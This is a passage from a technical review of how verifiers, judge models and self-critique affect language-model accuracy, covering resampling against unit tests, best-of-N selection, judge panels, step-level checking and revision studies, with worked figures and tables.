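The ceiling argument comes from *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The paper tested whether a cheap model could match an expensive one by trying again until its program passed the unit tests, as many researchers hoped at the time. Stroebl and colleagues drew at least 200 programs per task from most of their models on HumanEval. They used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether programs were correct. For several weaker models, programs that passed the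 original tests were still correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, so no number of attempts could close the gap.

They also considered the case where submitting a wrong program is worse than submitting nothing, as it often is with software. When the penalty for a wrong submission was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. Easy tasks yield a correct program within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after that are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to have a hidden bug. The success formula treats a wrong answer and no answer as equally bad, so it can make a large N look better than it is.

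Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs were wrong when weaker models wrote them. On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the tests passed a larger share of wrong programs when stronger models wrote them. Across 17 models, this false acceptance rate rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The findings are compatible because the first is a share of passing programs and the second is a share of wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%. With those false acceptance rates, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's, because the weak model writes many more wrong programs.

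A false acceptance rate measured on an old generator will thus usually underestimate the rate for a better one. Iyengar found the same ordering on MBPP and on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. With reward models, this can be corrected by adjusting the acceptance threshold for each generator, but a fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust. When Iyengar applied the same threshold to two generators' answers, the stronger generator's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of 19 reward models. After Iyengar adjusted each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, this was true of only nine of the 19, which is what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving higher scores to all of the stronger generator's answers, right and wrong.

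### Submitting the highest-scoring answer

Many systems submit the answer with the highest score instead of picking at random from those above a threshold. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that the accuracy of this method on a given question depends only on the solve rate, the number of answers and the verifier's ROC curve.

The proof starts with two answers. The system succeeds if both are correct, or if exactly one is correct and it gets the higher score. The probability of success at N = 2 is therefore p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the ROC curve. As N grows, the winning score rises, so success depends increasingly on which answers get the highest scores. The part of the ROC curve near zero false acceptances describes these answers. If the curve has slope m at the origin, the probability of success tends to mp/(mp + 1 − p). This is the precision ceiling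 with m in place of t/f. If the verifier scores some correct answers above every wrong one, the probability tends to 100%.

Two simple verifiers show how much this can matter. A lenient one gives a high score to 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, while a cautious one gives a high score to 70% of correct answers and to no wrong ones. Both give every other answer a low score, and the system breaks ties at random. The two verifiers have the same J (0.70), balanced accuracy (85%) and area under the ROC curve (0.85). If the generator is right 20% of the time, selecting with either verifier gives a correct answer 31.2% of the time at N = 2. At N = 16, this rises to 52.9% with the lenient verifier and 91.7% with the cautious one.

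So three standard measures of error detection can't distinguish two verifiers that differ by almost 39 points in use. Testing both with a few answers won't distinguish them either. Dorner and colleagues prove that results with few answers are in general compatible with any outcome as more are drawn, from failure to perfection. In a milder case from their experiments, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B were equally good verifiers for a small generator when it drew few answers, but a clear gap opened as it drew more. On single questions for which they had scored 1,000 answers, the theory predicted accuracy closely.

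Drawing more answers can lower accuracy if a few wrong answers get the highest scores. Dorner and colleagues show that this happens only when the ROC curve has a dent, meaning that answers in some higher range of scores are less likely to be correct than answers in a lower range. When the curve has no dents, drawing answers one at a time until one passes a strict threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws, though any advantage disappears at large N.

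A verifier whose highest scores are a good guide to correct answers on one kind of problem may be a poor guide on another. Iyengar tested a score from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers, on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, depending on N, while an answer picked from those that language-model judges accepted was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when a single judge was asked once.

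Researchers often compare verifiers by their best-of-N curves, and the differences are usually small. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied 185 sets of scored answers and found that the median curve was within about three points of its best value after ten answers. They calculated that, on a 100-question benchmark, a standard method needs 192,000 generated answers to establish a whole curve up to N = 64 to within three points, while their own method needs about 79,000. A gap of two or three points between two verifiers in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

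Any verifier should also be compared with majority voting, which submits the most common final answer and needs no verifier. Voting fails when the correct answer is rare. In Iyengar's results on MATH, its accuracy levelled off near 43% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while coverage reached 98%. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that a strong verifier can find a correct answer that voting would miss. Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the verifier's scores for all solutions that reach the same final answer. In *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025), it beat both majority voting and best-of-N on AIME 2024 problems with eight or more solutions, although the experiment used only two small generators.

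### Asking more judges

If one judge accepts too many wrong answers, taking a majority vote among several can help, provided their mistakes are independent. If most wrong answers fool most judges, a majority vote accepts more of them than a single judge would. For example, a single judge would probably accept a wrong answer that fools six judges in eight, but a majority vote would almost certainly accept it.

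The precision ceiling depends on t/f, the ratio of true to false acceptances, so extra votes lower it exactly when they multiply false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, comparing one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority vote of nine such calls.

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wrong answers accepted | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
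| Change in correct answers accepted | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Share of questions where the ceiling fell | 61% | – |
| Share of questions where the ceiling rose | – | 86% |
| Change in success, N = 4 to 64 | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. With nine calls, the judges accepted slightly more answers, both right and wrong, and success hardly changed. On GPQA, the judges disagreed more about wrong answers, so the majority rejected many of them. The gain grew with N, from 1.2 points with four answers to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64, as the formula predicts for a lower false acceptance rate.

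These gains don't account for the cost of the extra calls. When each judge call cost as much as generating an answer, always making nine calls left the system 3.8 points below the best use of the same budget on GPQA and 1.7 points below it on MATH-500. Making at most one call left it 2.6 points below on GPQA and 0.1 below on MATH-500. Even though error detection improved on GPQA, a developer could still have gotten worse results by spending too much of the budget on judge calls.

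Choosing judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, Kohli treated the majority label of 100 human annotators as correct. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation of φ, then k judges are worth about k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent ones. Kohli measured φ at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.6.

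The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On a second dataset the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points, and on a third by 2.5. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. More complex ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

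Some of this correlation probably comes from the task. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators themselves disagreed, and nine models that read an ambiguous sentence the same way will all count as wrong if most annotators read it differently. But Kohli found the same effective number of judges, 2.0, on the preference pairs of RewardBench, and Iyengar's MATH-500 result shows shared errors on problems with clear answers. Picking the best judge after seeing the results also slightly overstates its accuracy. It seems safe to expect a panel to be worth far fewer votes than it has members, though the GPQA result suggests it may still be worth more than its best member.

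### Verifiers for coding agents

Coding agents read a repository, edit several files and run commands, so each attempt takes a lot of computation and N is usually small. Rejecting a correct answer therefore matters more than it does in mathematics. Iyengar used 22 attempts by a 32-billion-parameter agent at each of 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that an agent resolves by writing a patch. The verifier, a language model, read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct, without running any code.

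With a single attempt, submitting every patch resolved 32.5% of issues. Submitting only patches that the verifier rated at 0.5 or higher resolved 25.1%. The success formula at N = 1 is simply tp, so the verifier must have accepted about 77% of the correct patches, and each of the others was a lost success with no further attempt to replace it. (A developer who would rather have no patch than a bad one might still want the filter.)

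The same verifier was useful once there were several attempts. The best threshold policy was to ignore it with one attempt, apply a low threshold with two and a stricter one with four or more. Averaged over one to 16 attempts, ignoring the verifier scored 3.6 points lower than using the best threshold for each number of attempts, and fixing the threshold at 0.5 scored 2.6 points lower. Submitting the top-scoring patch, with no threshold, did as well as the best threshold with one attempt, because it always submits something, and beat every threshold with two or more.

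This verifier also shows how a benchmark can exaggerate a verifier's value for selection. The area under its ROC curve was 0.79 across all patches but 0.75 among patches for the same issue. The verifier gave higher scores to patches for easy issues, and those patches are more often correct. This raises the overall figure but doesn't help in choosing between two patches for one issue.

On some programming tasks, a better verifier would barely improve results. On CodeContests, Iyengar used the tests published with each problem as the verifier, and they rarely accepted a wrong program. Success was still only about 15% at the largest budget, because none of the three generators ever solved most of the problems. Similarly, 26 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified were not resolved by any of 175 submitted systems.

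### JETTS

The most direct comparison of many judges in actual use is JETTS, a benchmark Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on eight datasets covering mathematics, programming and following instructions. The judges guided up to eight generators by picking the best of ten answers, steering a solution step by step, or writing critiques for revision.

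Generators differ a lot in how much room they leave for improvement, so for the first two uses Zhou and colleagues measure normalised helpfulness:

h = (accuracy with the judge − accuracy of the default answer) / (accuracy with perfect selection − accuracy of the default answer).

The default answer is the one the generator gives when it always picks the most probable next word. Suppose the default answer is right 60% of the time, at least one of the ten answers is right 80% of the time, and the judge's choice is right 64% of the time. Then h = (0.64 − 0.60)/(0.80 − 0.60) = 0.2. A negative h means the judge's choices were right less often than the default answers. For revision, the score is the accuracy of the revised answers divided by the accuracy of the default answer or the best-of-ten choice, whichever is higher, so a score below 1 is a loss.

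| Feedback model | Picking from ten (h) | Steering by steps (h) | Revision (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | −0.100 | 0.976 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | −0.021 | 0.996 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.138 | 0.951 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 | 0.046 | – |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 | 0.132 | – |
| Best ordinary reward model | 0.113 | – | – |
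| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | – | 0.195 | – |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 | – |

The best judges achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain from picking among ten answers. Choosing at random scores below zero because a default answer is usually better than a random sample, so a judge needs some skill to reach zero. Four of the ten judges scored below zero.

Small judges did much worse than large ones, although the two groups score similarly on RewardBench. Stylistic clues in RewardBench's pairs may explain this, but Dorner and colleagues' result suggests another reason. A benchmark of pairs measures roughly what happens at N = 2, and two judges with almost equal scores there can still differ in how often they rank a wrong answer first out of ten. JETTS can't distinguish between these explanations.

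Helpfulness varied even more between tasks than between judges. Almost every judge helped most with following instructions, helped somewhat with mathematics, and did harm in programming. Small models trained as judges were better than the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B at evaluating instruction-following but sometimes much worse at evaluating code, probably because their training emphasised chat. In mathematics, judges helped more the larger they were relative to the generator, and those a tenth of its size did harm on average. In programming, the judge's size made no difference.

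Having the judge compare all 45 pairs of answers worked better than having it score each answer from 1 to 5, except on one programming dataset. Judges scored leniently and often gave several answers the top mark, so the final choice was partly random. But comparing pairs takes a lot of computation, and on the two mathematics datasets where Zhou and colleagues could count votes, no judge reliably beat a majority vote. The two best judges beat it mainly when the generator was weaker.

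In revision, Themis came closest to matching its baseline, at 0.996, but probably not because its critiques were good. It chose so poorly among ten answers that its baseline was usually the default answer, which revised answers tended to resemble. Zhou and colleagues also found that even a perfect selector would get fewer correct answers from the revisions than from ten fresh attempts.

The best current models would surely score higher, especially in programming. The comparisons between types of feedback may hold true longer than the scores. In step-by-step search, a 7-billion-parameter process reward model beat judges ten times its size.

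### Checking each step

Step-by-step search selects among partial solutions. In JETTS, the generator writes ten candidate first lines and the judge keeps the best five. The generator then writes two continuations of each, giving ten again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

The potential advantage of checking each step comes from how errors accumulate. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a generator that writes a correct next step with probability at least α whenever all the previous steps are correct. Its chance of completing L steps correctly may be only α^L. For α = 0.8, that is 11% with ten steps and about one in 7,500 with 40. If a verifier checks each step and the generator tries again after every rejection, the success formula applies to each step separately, and the probability that the whole solution is correct is the step's precision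 ceiling raised to the power L.

The table compares this with a verifier that reads only complete solutions. The table assumes α = 0.8, a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and as many attempts as needed.

| Verifier | f | 10 steps (%) | 40 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.7 | 0.01 |
| Checks complete solutions | 0.2 | 35.1 | 0.06 |
| Checks complete solutions | 0.1 | 52.0 | 0.12 |
| Checks each step | 0.2 | 58.2 | 11.5 |
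| Checks each step | 0.1 | 76.0 | 33.4 |

At the same error rates, checking each step works much better than checking whole solutions, and its advantage grows with the length of the solution. It also takes less compute, since a rejection discards only one step instead of a whole solution. But the verifier's own errors compound with each step, so better error detection helps most on long tasks. Halving the false acceptance rate raises success by about a third on ten-step solutions and almost triples it on 40-step ones.

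In practice, the rates would not stay constant. Judging whether a half-finished solution is on track may be harder than judging a complete one, and a step can be valid without helping to reach a solution. Balcan and colleagues avoid the second problem by assuming that a correct partial solution can always be extended to a full one.

Their main result covers a verifier that is still learning which steps are correct. They construct a system that samples each step repeatedly, keeps one that the verifier accepts, and answers "I don't know" if the verifier rejects too many candidates in a row. How often the system gives wrong solutions depends only on how many wrong steps the verifier accepts. Wrongful rejections mostly make it give up more often. This agrees with the success formula, where wrongful rejections increase the number of attempts needed and false acceptances limit the highest possible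 success rate.

However, a verifier that never accepts a wrong step can learn very slowly. Suppose it starts with 1,024 candidate rules for what counts as a correct step, one of which is right. If it follows the majority of the rules that still fit the evidence, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it must never accept a wrong step, it has to reject any step that fails even one remaining rule, and in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes before it finds the right rule. In that worst case, allowing it to accept one wrong step reduces the total to one mistake.

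Wrongful rejections can also do indirect harm if the generator reacts to them. Balcan and colleagues describe a generator that, after the verifier rejects a correct step, starts proposing a particular wrong step that it would otherwise almost never write. A verifier trained on examples from a perfect verifier may well accept this wrong step, because a perfect verifier never causes this situation and so the examples don't include it. Training the verifier on the steps that follow its own mistakes solves the problem. The generator is artificial, but language models do respond to criticism, so something similar could happen in practice. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also observes that seemingly harmless errors in a step verifier can grow into complete failure during generation, and studies backtracking to earlier steps as a remedy.

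It is less clear whether models that locate errors better also select better answers. The strong result of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in JETTS fits the idea that they do, since this model was trained specifically to score steps. It even did fairly well in programming, although it was trained on mathematics. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure how well their judges locate errors. They did find that judges that were good at picking complete answers were generally also good at guiding a model step by step, which suggests that both tasks require much the same ability.

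A model's score for locating errors can also stay almost the same while its usefulness for choosing answers changes. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, extra training made a reward model stricter but barely changed its F1 score. Suppose a system uses the model to filter complete solutions, accepting the correct ones it recognises and the faulty ones whose first error it fails to locate. For a generator that is right 20% of the time, the extra training raises the ceiling on precision (the share of accepted solutions that are correct) from 40.8% to 42.8%, but lowers the success rate with a single attempt from 18.2% to 16.4%.

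## Revising an answer after the model criticises its own work

Unlike selection, revision can produce a correct answer when all the first answers are wrong. In self-critique, the model that wrote the answer also criticises it, so the system needs no second model, but the model has to detect a mistake it has just made.

### What revision adds and removes

Suppose a generator checks its answers, revises those it flags and leaves the rest alone. It flags some of its wrong answers (the detection rate) and some of its correct ones (the false-alarm rate). Revision then corrects a share of the flagged wrong answers (the repair rate) and spoils a share of the flagged correct ones (the harm rate). Adding up both effects gives

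new accuracy = old accuracy + (share wrong × detection rate × repair rate) − (share correct × false-alarm rate × harm rate).

The first row of the table describes a generator that is right 80% of the time, with a detection rate of 60%, a repair rate of 30%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a harm rate of 40%. Each later row changes only the values it lists.

| | Answers repaired (points) | Answers spoiled (points) | Net change (points) |
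|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3.6 | 3.2 | +0.4 |
| Detection rises to 90% | 5.4 | 3.2 | +2.2 |
| False alarms fall to 5% | 3.6 | 1.6 | +2.0 |
| Repair rises to 60% | 7.2 | 3.2 | +4.0 |
| Perfect detection, no false alarms | 6.0 | 0.0 | +6.0 |
| Detection rises to 90%, false alarms to 20% | 5.4 | 6.4 | −1.0 |

Better error detection helps, but the gain depends on how often the generator can fix the errors it is shown. Even a critic that flagged every error with no false alarms would add only six points, because the generator would still fail to fix 70% of its errors.

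In the last row, the critic catches more errors because it flags more answers overall, including correct ones. Its Youden index rises from 0.50 to 0.70, so it is a much better error detector by that measure, but revision now lowers accuracy.

Revision breaks even when the two terms are equal, so it helps only if

share correct / share wrong < (detection rate × repair rate) / (false-alarm rate × harm rate).

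With the starting rates, the right-hand side is 0.18/0.04 = 4.5, so revision helps a generator that is right less than about 82% of the time. A generator that is right half the time gains seven percentage points, while one that is right 95% of the time loses 2.9 because it has few errors to repair and many correct answers to spoil. To break even, the more accurate generator would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 2.4%.

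By the same condition, revising a single flagged answer is worthwhile only if the probability that it is wrong exceeds harm rate / (repair rate + harm rate), which is 57% here. A generator that is bad at repairs should therefore revise fewer of its flagged answers.

### How the dispute began

Several methods published in 2023 seemed to show that language models could improve their reasoning by criticising it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two of these methods had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. With the key, the model never revises a correct answer, so the false-alarm rate is effectively zero. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key, but without it fell to 91.5% after one round of self-critique and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge,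 one round without the key cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

Huang and colleagues also objected to the comparisons in other studies. Self-critique uses several model calls, so a fair baseline should too. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated one another's answers, they reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote of nine reached 88.2%. In another case, where the task was to write text containing a given set of words, the critique prompt contained instructions missing from the original prompt. Once the original prompt stated the requirement properly, the model scored 81.8%, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1%.

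Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone, except on tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. Self-correction also worked with reliable outside feedback, such as the results of running code, or after large-scale fine-tuning. They concluded that feedback was the bottleneck, since models could revise well once it was reliable. If so, better error detection should lead fairly directly to better answers.

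### Counts of repaired and spoiled answers

Most models criticise and revise in one step, so researchers usually observe only the combined outcomes: the share of all wrong answers that revision repairs (detection rate × repair rate) and the share of all correct answers that it spoils (false-alarm rate × harm rate). *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports both for 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task.

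| Model and task | Correct at first (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Correct answers spoiled (%) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 35.0 | 19.1 | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3 | 35.0 | 5.4 | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8 | 20.7 | 1.4 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5 | 48.1 | 4.2 | +6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 40.1 | 3.3 | +11.2 |

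The first two rows show how much the starting accuracy matters. Both models corrected 35% of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones. Yet the larger model lost accuracy while the smaller one gained 25 points, because the smaller one had so few correct answers at first. If it had started at 80% accuracy, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy by about eight points.

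The 25-point gain is also less impressive because the first score was only 17%. Llama-3.1-8B solves most GSM8K problems when it writes out its reasoning, so a score that low suggests that the initial setup was poor. Revision probably gave the model a second chance to do what a better first prompt would have achieved. Kamoi and colleagues called comparisons with such weak first answers unfair.

Pushing a model to be more critical does not solve the problem. Zhang tested 11 models on BoolQ with five revision instructions, ranging from strongly encouraging the model to keep its answer to strongly encouraging it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and pushing harder for a switch increased the number of correct answers made wrong by more than the number of wrong answers fixed. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) also reports that changing the prompt creates a trade-off between keeping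 correct answers and fixing wrong ones.

Revising only the answers predicted to benefit might work better than revising every answer. Zhang trained a small classifier to make this prediction from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, accuracy was 80.8% before revision, 72.3% after revising every answer and 86.0% when the classifier chose which answers to revise. But on Corr2Cause, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier produced no improvement. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records do not establish that every classifier was tested on fresh questions.

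The identity assumes that unflagged answers stay the same, which may not hold when a prompt asks for a new solution. In Li (2026), *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Claude 3 Haiku detected only 10% of its wrong solutions to grade-school problems but repaired 29% when asked to check and correct them, presumably because it solved some problems again without detecting a mistake. GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and repaired 27%. This is not strong evidence that detection is unimportant, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions. A model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5 may just have been more likely to call any solution wrong, including correct ones. Both models are also old and weak.

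### Detecting errors without gaining accuracy

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. A model first answered a question. It then received the same question with an earlier answer and a short explanation, said whether it agreed, and gave its own answer. Crowdworkers followed the same procedure. Models and people revised their own answers in some versions of the test and one another's in others.

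The main mathematics task, MalAlgoQA, has 709 multiple-choice questions. Each gives a problem, a selected answer that may be wrong, and four lines of reasoning, and asks which one leads to that answer. The other tasks were to infer a film rating from a review and to answer questions about the order of events. Tao and colleagues also had the models answer again without seeing their first answers, which separates the effect of revising from the effect of simply trying again. They ran each condition ten times.

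On MalAlgoQA, revising was no better than trying again for four of the five main models, and it lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by two points. Revising made every model's film-rating predictions worse. A more neutral prompt, which asked for changes only when the model found a specific error, reduced this damage but did not eliminate it. On the event-ordering task, Tao and colleagues' table shows a significant gain of 1.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they write that no model improved significantly. The crowdworkers improved on all three tasks, and their average on MalAlgoQA rose from 83% to 88%.

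The models were not blind to their mistakes. On MalAlgoQA, they changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones. (For film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6.)

Revision can fail to improve accuracy even when a model changes wrong answers many times as often as correct ones. Changing a correct multiple-choice answer always makes it wrong. If the model changes a wrong answer to one of the other three options at random, it has a one-in-three chance of being right. A model that is right 80% of the time has four correct answers for every wrong one, so it must change wrong answers more than 4 × 3 = 12 times as often as correct ones before revision helps. At 95% accuracy, it must change them more than 57 times as often.

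Tao and colleagues then removed the need for the models to detect their own errors by telling each one whether its first answer was correct, without revealing the right option. This is equivalent to a perfect critic whose only feedback is "right" or "wrong".

| Model | First answer (%) | Revised alone (%) | Revised after being told (%) | Wrong answers repaired after being told (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
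| Mistral Large | 75.0 | 74.1 | 77.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 77.6 | 75.7 | 81.6 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 79.1 | 86.5 | 33.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9 | 80.7 | 87.2 | 37.2 |

With perfect error detection, these four models scored 2.6 to 6.4 points higher than on their first answers. DeepSeek-R1, which started at 94.8%, corrected 41.3% of its errors and scored 1.1 points higher than when it revised unaided. So better detection improved results, partly by stopping the models from changing correct answers.

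But the models were poor at repairing their errors. Choosing at random among the three remaining options would have repaired a third of the errors, and two of the models repaired only half that many. Mistral Large would have scored about 83% if it had guessed whenever it learned that it was wrong. This counts against the view that feedback is the only bottleneck, although the models were told only whether their answers were right, and a critique that explained the error might have helped them more.

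The five main models date from 2024 and January 2025. Tao and colleagues repeated the basic test on MalAlgoQA with two newer models. GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1% after revising, and GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%. This suggests that the lack of improvement wasn't confined to older models, at least on this task and with this prompt. They didn't repeat the test in which models are told which answers are wrong, so these results don't show whether newer models have become better at correcting those answers.

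Tao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that a model that rereads its own answer receives no new information about the correct one. That is true in a narrow sense, but a model can also improve by doing more work with the information it already has. A person who multiplies two large numbers and checks the result by division gets no outside information but still catches mistakes.

### Tasks with easy checks

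In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on tasks including SAT, where the model must assign true or false to each variable so that a logical formula is true. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires substituting the values into the formula.

All five models improved on SAT. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, correcting almost three quarters of its errors without changing any correct answers to wrong ones. The other models made correct answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. Across the subtasks of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning problems, self-correction also tended to help more where answers were easier to check, though Stav and colleagues used language models to rate how easy checking was.

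Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 11% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Self-correction changed more than three quarters of those correct answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose to 13.5% because there were so many wrong answers to replace. The model very probably could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A rise in accuracy after self-critique is therefore weak evidence of error detection when most of the first answers are wrong.

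### Strengthening the model's internal critique

The most direct way to test whether detection matters is to change it inside the model and measure the effect on accuracy. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, came close to doing this with four small reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into a model's chain of thought and let it continue. In 55% to 78% of cases for three models on GSM8K, the error carried through to a wrong conclusion, but the model then gave the correct final answer.

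Phan and colleagues compared the model's internal activations in these recoveries with those in ordinary correct runs. They call the average difference the critique vector. Adding this vector to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the model's tendency to look for errors, and subtracting it should weaken that tendency. On ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution, adding the vector raised accuracy on faulty solutions by about five points for all four models. But it sometimes made a model more likely to object to correct solutions.

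The vector also affected final answers. With an inserted error, Qwen3-4B solved 77% of GSM8K problems without the vector, almost 90% with it added and slightly more than 50% with it subtracted. This is good evidence that changing a model's tendency to criticise its work can change its accuracy, although the vector may do more than improve error detection, for example by making the model reason for longer.

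The gains were much smaller on ordinary problems. Across four models and four benchmarks, adding the vector raised accuracy in seven of 16 comparisons, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in seven. The average gain was about 1.2 points. Subtracting the vector lowered accuracy in 13 of the 16, by 2.8 points on average. Some of these figures are uncertain, because a single AIME problem is worth 3.3 points and the unmodified Qwen3-4B scores 57.7% on GSM8K in this experiment but about 96% elsewhere in the paper. Still, the models' existing tendency to criticise their own work seems useful, and strengthening it seems to add little.

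Errors inserted into a model's reasoning may be unusually easy to fix, because the model could have solved the problem without the tampering. When the models reached a wrong conclusion on their own, they corrected it in the final answer at most 11% of the time. Many of those problems were probably too hard for them. Results on inserted errors can therefore exaggerate the benefit of better detection for a model's own mistakes.

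### Training a model to criticise

Fine-tuning can improve detection and repair together. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, had a model solve mathematics problems and criticise its solutions. They kept only the critiques that ended in the correct answer and trained the model on them. In a second stage, they used reinforcement learning with rewards for useful reflection, as judged by a stronger model, and for correct answers. (Training a model on its own judgements raises further problems.)

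To count repairs, Wang and colleagues gave the trained model a different, weaker model's first answer to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven of these first answers were correct.

| Model revising the answers | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After critique fine-tuning | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 9 | 1 | 15 |

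Training mainly increased the number of wrong answers the model corrected, since there were few correct answers that it could make wrong by revising. The sample is tiny, but a rise from one correction to nine is unlikely to be luck. The counts do not show whether the model noticed more errors or became better at fixing them.

A capable model can evidently do worse by revising a bad solution than by ignoring it. Before training, the model solved 55.6% of these problems from scratch, but only 20% after reading the weaker model's solutions. Even after all the training, its revisions were right 50% of the time, compared with 63.1% when it started from scratch.

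Critique training also improved the model's first answers. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7%, compared with 59.1% after training on an equal number of its own correct solutions. Extra training alone is therefore less likely to explain the gain, though the critiques also contained correct answers to problems the model had first got wrong. After the second stage, the average reached 65.1%.

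### Revising several answers and voting

Other systems try to limit the damage from false alarms by revising several answers at once. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a model writes eight solutions to a problem and then revises each one in four rounds. In every round, it continues or rewrites the solution, criticises it and corrects it. The system then chooses the most common final answer, which can still be correct if revision spoils one correct solution.

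Bilal and colleagues also ran the system without the critique step, which isolates what the criticism adds.

| Model and benchmark | Vote of eight answers (%) | Revised without critique (%) | Revised with critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 29.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5 | 23.0 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 79.0 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

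The full system clearly beat voting, but most of the gain came from reworking the solutions. Explicit criticism added 1.2 to 2.3 points for the larger model and 1.5 to 2.4 for the smaller one. The critique step also requires extra model calls. The full system makes 104 calls per problem, compared with eight for the simple vote, and Bilal and colleagues did not test a vote with the same amount of computation. More rounds didn't always help. On AMC, another competition, the smaller model with eight solutions scored 32.5% after four rounds and 27.5% after five.

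### What reasoning models have changed

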